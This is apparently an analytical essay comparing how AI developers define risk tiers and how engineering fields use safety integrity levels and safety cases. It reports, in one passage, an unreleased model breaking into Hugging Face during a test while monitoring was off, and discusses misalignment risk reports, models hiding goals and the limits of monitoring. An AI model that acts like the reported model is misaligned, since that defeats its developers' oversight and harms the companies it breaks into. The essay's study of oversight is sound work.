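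If the baseline is updated as new models are released, a large total increase in risk can go unnoticed. Suppose each of six successive models raises the success rate by 20% over the previous one. The rate triples (1.2⁶ ≈ 3), yet an assessor could call each step small. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but gets harder to test against as it ages, because few volunteers in 2026 still work as they did in 2021, and many ordinary search engines now include AI.

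The verbs in the thresholds also leave room for disagreement. OpenAI's High threshold is about creating a threat, while Anthropic's is about making or obtaining a weapon and also using it. Read literally, Anthropic's threshold excludes a model that helps people grow a virus but not spread it. But an assessor could reasonably argue that helping with the hardest step counts as helping with the whole project.

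### Automated research and cyberattack

The thresholds for automated AI research differ even more, partly because each company measures a model against its own staff. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Google DeepMind's higher research level requires a model that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost. A model that could replace everyone at four times the cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's.

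OpenAI's Critical threshold, which doesn't mention cost, requires either a superhuman research agent or progress at five times the 2024 speed, sustained for several months. At that speed, OpenAI would get from its o1 model to the much better o3 in about four weeks. Anthropic's second test is met if the rate of progress doubles, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. If AI tripled the rate of progress, Anthropic could declare its threshold crossed while OpenAI was still well short of the fivefold speedup in its definition. Google DeepMind's lower research level requires only that progress has accelerated "substantially".

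OpenAI also has a High threshold for research. A model reaches it when it helps as much as a very good mid-career engineer would if every OpenAI researcher had one as an assistant. Neither of the other companies has a research threshold this low.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's High threshold covers models that remove bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. Its Critical threshold covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind again uses expected harm, so its assessors need to estimate how well defenders would respond.

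Anthropic still applies cyber safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026), which reports tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes them as one model with two sets of protections. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks. A company can therefore protect against a danger without having a tier for it, but outsiders then have no published threshold at which the protections must become stronger.

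### How the companies classified their own models

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. By August 2026, it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity, and it confirmed that rating in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model High for biology, as a precaution, and below High for self-improvement.

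Anthropic's classifications rose more slowly. It released Claude Opus 4.5 under ASL-3, the standard it had applied to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. In 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as above the threshold for known weapons but below the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research.

Google DeepMind's framework defines levels but does not list the models that have reached them. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with government authorities.

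These are different models, and different people tested them in different ways, so nobody can use the labels to rank them. Similar labels can also mean quite different things. Astra and Opus 5 are both below their companies' lowest thresholds for automated research. For Astra, this means that it helps OpenAI's researchers less than giving each of them a good engineer as an assistant would. For Opus 5, it means only that the model can't replace Anthropic's entire research staff and hasn't dramatically accelerated progress. A model could be far more useful than a good assistant and still fall below Anthropic's threshold.

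The tests add another source of disagreement. OpenAI used four biology tests to judge whether Astra had reached High, and compared the scores with those of human experts:

| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | OpenAI's indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | 63% | 90% | 80% |
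| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48% | 63% | 36% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may know the answer. This gives an upper bound on the model's score, and the result of the third test depends on it. OpenAI is also considering retiring the third and fourth tests, since models may have become too good at them for the scores to be informative. Retiring them would leave one test above its threshold and one below. A company that treated refusals differently, or chose different tests, could easily have found the same evidence less alarming.

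OpenAI used four prediction tasks to check for Critical capability in biology. One was to predict which altered virus shells would package successfully. Astra scored 0.528 on it, below the preliminary threshold of 0.600, and also missed the thresholds on the other three tasks. None of the four tasks requires a model to run a laboratory from start to finish, so they could miss the invented model above, even though OpenAI's definition of Critical clearly covers it.

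Anthropic relied on a different kind of evidence for its higher weapons threshold. An outside review by MCNAIR finds that the decision to put Mythos 5.1 below that threshold depended mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts. The testers found that the model lacked strategic judgement and did not offer expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. OpenAI might therefore put a model that was excellent at predicting mutations but poor at strategy in a higher tier than Anthropic would, even if both companies used the same definition.

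### When the definition changes

A model can also change tier within one company when the company revises the tier. Anthropic introduced its threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025.

In February 2026 Anthropic merged the two research thresholds, which raised the lowest one. In its changelog, Anthropic described that version of the policy as a comprehensive rewrite and gave no separate reason for the merger. A model that could replace every entry-level researcher, but not the senior ones, would have crossed the lower threshold in January. In March it would have crossed no research threshold unless it had also accelerated progress enough. Such a model could still face scrutiny under the new policy's separate threshold for misaligned AI that could sabotage important work.

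Anthropic revised the new definition twice within five months. It described the April changes as mostly clarifications, with some substantive changes to match what it had meant. The July revision excluded steady or slowing progress, and in it Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic has also changed its higher weapons threshold. In March 2025 the threshold was substantial help for the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an outside record of changes to company documents, summarises a later version as help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. In May 2026 Anthropic replaced this with the current test, which a model meets if it can substitute for a world-leading specialist.

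According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic called the May change a clarification. If the summary of the old wording is right, the change could also affect which models are covered. Suppose a model halves the time a good team takes to develop a new weapon, but the team still needs its specialist. The older wording could cover that model, but the newer wording doesn't. Such a case is plausible, because Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below the threshold but thought that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

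The new wording took effect two days before Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. It probably made little difference to that release, because Anthropic found Opus 4.8 no more capable than its best existing model.

The other companies have made similar changes. In April 2025 OpenAI split its "Model Autonomy" category into three. It kept a formal threshold only for self-improvement, which it considered a distinct and possibly irreversible danger. It moved long-running autonomous action and self-replication to a list for further research, because it thought its account of how they could cause harm needed more work.

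Astra's cyber abilities were only one reason for the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026. Constantin reports that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is a good reason to revise a framework, because the people who wrote the rules had not expected what happened.

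Google DeepMind sharpened its critical levels in September 2025 to reserve the strictest treatment for the most serious threats. It introduced the tracked levels in April 2026, so a model that added only a moderate risk of a chemical attack would have been below every threshold in March and could have reached one in May.

### Laws and industry bodies

Lawmakers have begun to require safety frameworks, but they have mostly left the thresholds to the companies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use, but it doesn't prescribe a common set. The European Union's code of practice goes further by naming four risks that companies must assess: weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A company that follows the code therefore has to deal with cyberattacks even if its own policy has no threshold for them, but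 it still writes its own tiers.

New York's RAISE Act shows how definitions can converge. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, while California's threshold is 50. The governor signed the act that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

So far, these laws have led companies to write additional documents rather than adopt the same tiers. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties, and it covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The company's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as something far larger, so an attack that killed 200 people would count only under the first. Yet the middle weapons tier in the Frontier Governance Framework has almost the same wording as High in the Preparedness Framework, so nearly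 the same description of ability is tied to two very different amounts of harm.

When OpenAI published the legal framework in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also keeps the legal definitions separate, in compliance documents. Elsewhere it uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, for dangers such as the destabilisation of global systems.

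METR (2025) has published a template with example wording and blanks that any developer can fill in. It draws mainly on the EU code, with additions from company policies and SB 53. METR warns that the template is not state of the art and doesn't reduce risks to acceptable levels. A company could therefore use the template, comply with much of the law, and still pose risks that METR considers unacceptable.

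Companies borrow from each other voluntarily too. OpenAI modelled its capabilities and safeguards reports on Anthropic's, and borrowed some of Meta's criteria for choosing which dangers to track. OpenAI also uses feedback from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Google DeepMind lists the forum's technical reports among its influences. This borrowing has made the companies' documents more alike, but their thresholds still differ.

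The closest thing to a shared scale is RAND's set of security levels. Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4 for models that could help create novel biological weapons. Google DeepMind recommends "2+" for its critical weapons level, because it thinks the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. Since both companies use RAND's numbers, a reader can see how far apart their recommendations are, and that part of the gap comes from different assumptions about the attacker. The comparison may be inexact, because Google DeepMind follows RAND's goals for each level but not necessarily the specific measures RAND lists.

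### Should everyone use the same definition?

The companies argue for more harmonisation. Anthropic wants countries to align their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to adopt harmonised rules on transparency and accountability and strengthen them as capabilities grow. Google DeepMind says its security recommendations will work only if the whole field adopts them.

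If two definitions put the same model in different tiers, the company with the looser definition can release it sooner and with cheaper safeguards, and its competitors will be tempted to loosen theirs. Different definitions also make it hard for a regulator or customer to tell whether a company has a safer model or just a higher threshold.

However, nobody yet knows which definition is best. If a legislature had written Anthropic's February definition of automated research into law, it would have needed to amend the law by July. Engineering standards change much more slowly. Almost 17 years will have passed between the second and third editions of IEC 61508. Lawmakers could avoid some amendments by letting a technical body update the definitions, but that body would also lack evidence about which definition is best.

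Different definitions can also fill each other's gaps. OpenAI's definition includes a model that can make a known virus on its own, which falls below Anthropic's higher threshold. Anthropic's wording is clearer about what expert help means. If every company had copied Anthropic's policy, none would have had a threshold for cyberattacks when Astra arrived.

People learn much less from competing definitions if nobody applies them to the same model. Engineers learned how well risk graphs and layer-of-protection analysis agree by rating the same hazards with both. AI companies generally classify only their own models, using their own definitions. OpenAI could publish whether Astra would reach Google DeepMind's cyber threshold and each of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds. It would mostly need to interpret tests it has already run.

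Companies could also agree now on the parts of a definition that require little new science, such as a baseline year, a minimum number of deaths and a rule for scoring refusals. Disagreements about a tier would then more likely be about what the model can do. It is harder to decide how much a model must help a novice before it is too dangerous, and it seems too early to require every company to give the same answer.

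## Should levels be kept, repaired or replaced by safety arguments?

A shared definition would make tiers easier to compare, but it wouldn't show that tiers are a good way to manage risk. Engineers have shared IEC 61508's definition of a SIL since the 1990s and still disagree about whether to use SILs. Thomas would abolish them, Bishop would redefine the label that applies to software, and Redmill would keep them as a convenient tool for people who understand their limits. Some AI developers are now trying another option, writing an argument that a particular system is safe enough.

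### Abolish, redefine or keep?

Thomas thinks SILs damage safety. A developer who has to meet SIL 3 for a function that runs continuously can't show that the software fails dangerously less than once in ten million hours, but can easily show that the team used the techniques listed for SIL 3. So the team works through the list, and complying with the standard takes the place of making the system safe. Thomas adds that process correlates little with safety.

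That last step is the weakest, because the avionics study he relies on compared only two neighbouring levels. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. Even if the listed techniques work well, a team trying to complete a list has little reason to look for a danger the list doesn't cover.

Thomas proposes replacing the four levels with one core set of properties that developers must demonstrate for every safety system. Every system would have a formal specification and be written in a precisely defined programming language with good checking tools. The only acceptable evidence that a system meets a safety requirement would be an independently reviewed proof or a statistically valid test. If developers had neither, they would have to say so, get the agreement of the main people affected, and settle in advance who would be liable for an accident.

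Most developers with very low targets would probably need that exception, but everyone involved would then know about the gap between the claim and the evidence. A buyer who reads "SIL 3" can easily miss that gap.

Thomas also wants developers to guarantee that their systems have no defects, and an independent party to hold the records for accident investigators. If early use contradicted an assumption, the owner would have to withdraw the system and reassess it. For example, the reactor's owner assumed that pressure would become dangerously high once every five years. If this happened twice a year, explosions would be ten times as frequent as the owner had agreed to tolerate, even if the shutdown was as reliable as its makers promised.

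Finally, he would raise the permitted failure rates, because most failures don't cause accidents. Suppose only 1 dangerous failure in 100 leads to an accident and the new limits are a hundred times higher. A function now at SIL 1 could then fail once in 1,000 hours, and six months of testing could verify it. A function now at SIL 3 would still need 53 years of testing. IEC 61508 already lets engineers set a less strict target when other protections prevent some accidents, so part of this change needs no new standard.

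Bishop would keep SILs for safety functions, where people can count failures, and give software a separate "software safety integrity level", defined by the number of dangerous faults likely to remain in the program. His worst-case formula gives a limit for SIL 1 of 0.27 dangerous faults on average. Developers would then have to show that their techniques leave few enough faults, as well as showing that they used those techniques.

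This is a better target for developers, who count faults anyway, and it makes the effect of program size obvious. But developers soon run short of evidence at higher levels. The SIL 1 limit amounts to a 73% chance that a program has no dangerous faults. If ten comparable programs from the same process had none, the developers could claim to meet that limit with 95% confidence. For SIL 3 they would need about 1,100 such programs, and someone would have to establish that none of them had a dangerous fault.

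Bishop would also relax the limits for systems in which either of two different programs can stop the reactor. Only the dangerous faults that the programs share would count. If 1 dangerous fault in 10 appears in both, a pair that needs SIL 2 could use two programs that each meet only the SIL 1 limit. This is slightly too lenient, since different faults can make both programs fail on the same difficult input.

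He also suggests adding bands for less demanding systems, down to one dangerous failure in 1,000 hours. The SIL 1 project he studied would fit in these new bands. Because few of that project's faults were dangerous, he suggests designing software so that its faults do less damage, instead of trying to remove them all.

Redmill is less radical, although he shows that engineers could do everything a SIL does without one. A contract could state the permitted rate of dangerous failures instead of a level, and a standard could tie its development methods to that rate. Anyone who has derived a SIL properly already knows the rate. Redmill would still keep SILs because the standards already use them, and he thinks it is too late to ignore them.

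Redmill worries that SILs look simple. Some engineers work out a level and neglect the safety analysis that should come before it. He wants clearer guidance, training for managers as well as engineers, and separate studies of how each program is most likely to fail, since its level does not indicate this.

Redmill also describes a conflict with British law that training wouldn't remove. The law requires companies to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable". Thomas quotes the courts' test, under which a company must act unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But engineers choose the SIL at the start of a project and find out what is practicable only during design. Suppose a function needs SIL 1, and halfway through the design someone notices that a cheap second sensor would prevent nine failures in ten. The law would probably require the sensor even though the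 standard doesn't. Redmill calls for research on this conflict but doesn't offer a solution.

### What levels are good for

The critics say less about what people would lose without levels, such as a short label that helps them coordinate. Karnofsky, who led the redrafting of Anthropic's policy, thinks the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the old policy and its ASL-3 standard. Many teams with different managers and priorities had to cooperate to build filters into products, keep them fast and cheap, deal with customers whose legitimate requests were blocked, and make sure that partners selling access to the models ran the same filters. A publicly declared goal gave all of them a reason to help. Karnofsky is an insider, but he was arguing for replacing much of that policy, so his praise for this part of it is fairly credible.

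Levels also help people match effort to danger. A small company that makes guards for cutting machines can look up what SIL 2 requires instead of working out from first principles how careful to be. Thomas replies that strong methods save money and should be used everywhere. That may be true of better programming languages, but it is less plausible for independent assessment or frequent proof tests, which cost money each time.

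A concrete rule is also easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a technician tested a controller in the last six months without judging a long argument that the controller is safe. Thomas would keep this advantage, because he would in effect replace the four levels with core requirements that set one demanding minimum for everyone.

But many of the rules attached to levels are less concrete. Graydon, in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, gives an example from ISO 26262, the car standard. For verifying a software design, the standard highly recommends two kinds of analysis that he classes as formal, but gives "formal verification" only the weaker rating of recommended. He thinks developers and assessors could understandably disagree about what is good enough. He also mentions anecdotes about developers shopping for lenient assessors.

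### How a safety case works

Britain's Ministry of Defence has tried both levels and safety arguments. The 1996 issue of Defence Standard 00-56 used SILs to choose design rules and techniques. From Issue 3, in 2004, the ministry stopped prescribing SILs and relied mainly on the safety case. Graydon cites Issue 4 as an example of a standard that requires developers to link their evidence to their safety claims with an argument. Under such a standard, an independent analyst then examines the argument critically.

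*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters as much as the system, as with Redmill's "SIL 3 pump".

The reactor's shutdown program can serve as an invented example. Its developers might set out part of their case like this:

- **Claim:** the program fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000.
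- **Evidence:** it handled 46,000 simulated demands in a row without a failure.
- **Reasoning:** a program that failed more often than claimed would have had less than a 1% chance of doing this.
- **Assumptions:** the simulated demands resemble real ones, the test would have revealed any failure, and the tested version is the one in the plant.

A critic can object to this argument in two ways. A record of the program failing in the plant would be evidence against the claim. Evidence that the company is careless about software versions would undermine the step from the test result to the claim, even if the result is correct, because the testers may have tested a different program. Graydon explains that philosophers call both kinds of objection "defeaters".

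The assessor starts with the evidence and works upwards, judging how well each step supports the next. Someone then decides whether the remaining doubt is acceptable, given what would happen if the claim were wrong. A SIL requires similar judgements, but its users rarely see them. With a safety case, a reader who distrusts the simulator can see which claims depend on it.

### Anthropic gives up its future levels

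Anthropic moved partly from levels to safety arguments in February 2026. Its old policy had tiers for models more capable than its current ones, although it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. The new policy recommends that developers at certain thresholds provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic promises to promote this recommendation, but not to follow it if other developers don't.

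Anthropic also dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It committed instead to publishing a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. It also promised to make a significant effort to match competitors' safeguards when those safeguards are more effective and cost about the same.

Karnofsky's reasons closely resemble Thomas's case against SILs. Karnofsky argues that when staff think a requirement is unreasonable, they work hard to satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose. He thought the requirements for the next levels were out of reach, so staff could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or make small improvements and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon. He also felt pressure to place models below the next thresholds because of the prospect of a forced pause.

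He also thinks the old policy had too many purposes. It was meant to recommend what would make AI safe worldwide, assess Anthropic's own risks, and push the company's staff to build safeguards. One company may have no hope of meeting a standard that is right for the world. The industry recommendations, the risk reports and the roadmap now serve these purposes separately.

Karnofsky would still list specific controls where people understand them well, as they do for ASL-3. For more capable models, he prefers something like drug regulation, in which developers must make a case that the risk is low but can choose how to make it.

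Williams and Freund's first reaction was rather negative. They think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the promise to pause. Breaking that promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps government action. Admitting in a risk report that the danger is too high, but justifying the release anyway, won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

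A "strong argument" is also a vaguer test than a list of controls. Karnofsky says it is fair, as far as it goes, to worry that vaguer policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. Williams and Freund say Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it chooses its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its public reports.

How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the old promise was. A footnote in the old policy let the company weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they ended up preferring an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors did less, whereas now it starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen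 if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

The engineers' criticisms support only part of this change. They are good reasons not to write a detailed list of controls for models that nobody has built, but they don't explain why a company should be free to continue without a strong safety argument. Anthropic could have dropped the list and still promised to stop whenever it couldn't make such an argument. Karnofsky would object that this could mean pausing alone, which he expects would encourage the company's rivals.

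OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers should need structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes safety cases harder to build for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

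By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases. It also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It was still classifying models as High or Critical in September, so for now it seems to be keeping its levels and adding safety arguments to them.

OpenAI says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In a safety argument, that is useful evidence for the claim that staff can stop a misbehaving model before it does serious harm. But if the monitors take an hour to notice the problem, the response takes an hour and 35 seconds. So developers also need evidence of how quickly staff detect problems and how much damage a model could do in the meantime. OpenAI's decision to run frontier training without live internet access helps limit that damage.

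### Do arguments do better?

People who write a safety case usually know what conclusion they want, so they can easily collect evidence for it and overlook the rest. This confirmation bias has had deadly results. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Those responsible for it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Work on that safety case began in 2001, before the ministry stopped prescribing SILs, so we can't tell from the accident whether the later issues of the standard improved matters.

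One remedy is to look deliberately for defeaters, which are reasons a claim could be wrong. Graydon describes a method in which developers write down the reasoning behind each claim, search for defeaters, fix the serious ones, and explain why the rest are acceptable. Anecdotes suggest that this finds real problems, but it is hard to turn the result into a measure of confidence. For example, if developers have dealt with three of the four defeaters they found, the reader still needs to know what the fourth is and how thoroughly they searched for others.

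Changing the document's purpose may also help. Karnofsky points out that a safety case exists to show that a system meets a standard, whereas a risk report is supposed to describe the risk, whatever it is. People writing a risk report should therefore find it easier to report bad news. They still work for a company that wants to release the model, so this can reduce the pressure on them but not remove it.

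Writing things down also has benefits. Karnofsky worked on Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards, and says writing it gave the company a much clearer view of its weakest points. Afterwards, when someone suggested changing the filters, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next report.

Safety arguments don't solve the problem of measuring confidence. Anthropic's August 2026 case on misaligned models consists of eight claims, and Anthropic listed four ways the case could be wrong. One claim is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim, including experience with earlier models and direct tests of the current ones. Taken separately, two of them lead Anthropic to call such misalignment "unlikely", and the other two only "somewhat unlikely".

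Several weak pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose a reader starts with even odds of misalignment and takes "unlikely" to mean a 20% chance and "somewhat unlikely" to mean 35%. If the four lines of evidence are independent, together they lower the reader's estimate to about 2%. If they all fail when a model is good at hiding its goals, the estimate stays at about 20%, because together they are little stronger than the best one alone. Engineers face the same problem when they combine two SIL 2 systems.

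Experts also disagree about how much the same evidence proves. In a study that Graydon describes, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright asked twelve experts how likely an example system was to fail, and let them revise their answers after discussion. Three remained doubtful and gave it a very high failure rate. The average estimates of the other nine still differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, or two to three SILs.

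Even a single expert's opinion can be hard to summarise. Bloomfield and colleagues represent it as a log-normal distribution, a spread of possible failure rates with a long tail towards the bad ones. From their formulas:

average failure rate = most believable failure rate × e^(1.5σ²)

Here σ measures the expert's uncertainty. Suppose the most believable rate is 3 dangerous failures in 100 million hours, well inside the SIL 3 band, and σ is 1.24. The average rate is then ten times higher, in the SIL 2 band, and the expert should give the system only about a 40% chance of meeting SIL 3. The expert could truthfully say that the most believable rate meets SIL 3, but a reader could easily take this to mean that the system probably does.

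Some researchers assign a probability to every step of a safety argument and combine them by computer. Graydon objects that for critical software many of those probabilities are just expert opinions, so the result may be "superficially plausible nonsense". He suggests an experiment in which two groups of experts assess the same evidence, one using this method and the other a simpler one. Disagreement within a group would show that some of its members are wrong.

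Another proposal, by the safety researcher Weaver, returns to levels. Weaver distrusted such calculations and had developers grade the confidence in each claim, with four levels as an example. Under his tables, two level 3 premises that support a claim in different ways can justify a level 4 conclusion. Weaver offered no evidence that the tables were sound, and Graydon makes the same complaint about the IEC 61508 rule for combining two systems. Graydon concludes that no existing method of expressing confidence, including SILs, suits every purpose.

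So a safety case is only as good as its reviewer, who needs access to the evidence. For example, in METR's first review of Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at Anthropic's request.

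Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have believed.

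This is much more informative than agreement on a model's tier. If the risk is low mainly because the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the argument weakens with each more capable model, even if the safeguards stay the same. The review also shows that a reader with only the public argument would have trusted the monitoring too much.

METR had much more access for its next review, including extensive data that Anthropic has not published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

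Karnofsky could fairly cite this as support for separating risk assessment from the consequences of crossing a threshold. Under the old policy, the same disagreement about a threshold could have become a dispute about whether Anthropic had to slow down. But his critics could cite this too, because Anthropic can now cross an important threshold with few automatic consequences.

Companies also choose who reviews them. Karnofsky worries about conflicts of interest, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the small field of AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. In Anthropic's August report, Claude reviews the misalignment assessment of its own model family. Claude may well catch errors in the reasoning, but its opinion on whether Claude is hiding something is worth much less.

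OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI has rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. METR now assesses both companies, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both sets of arguments, just as one stuck sensor can disable two protection systems.
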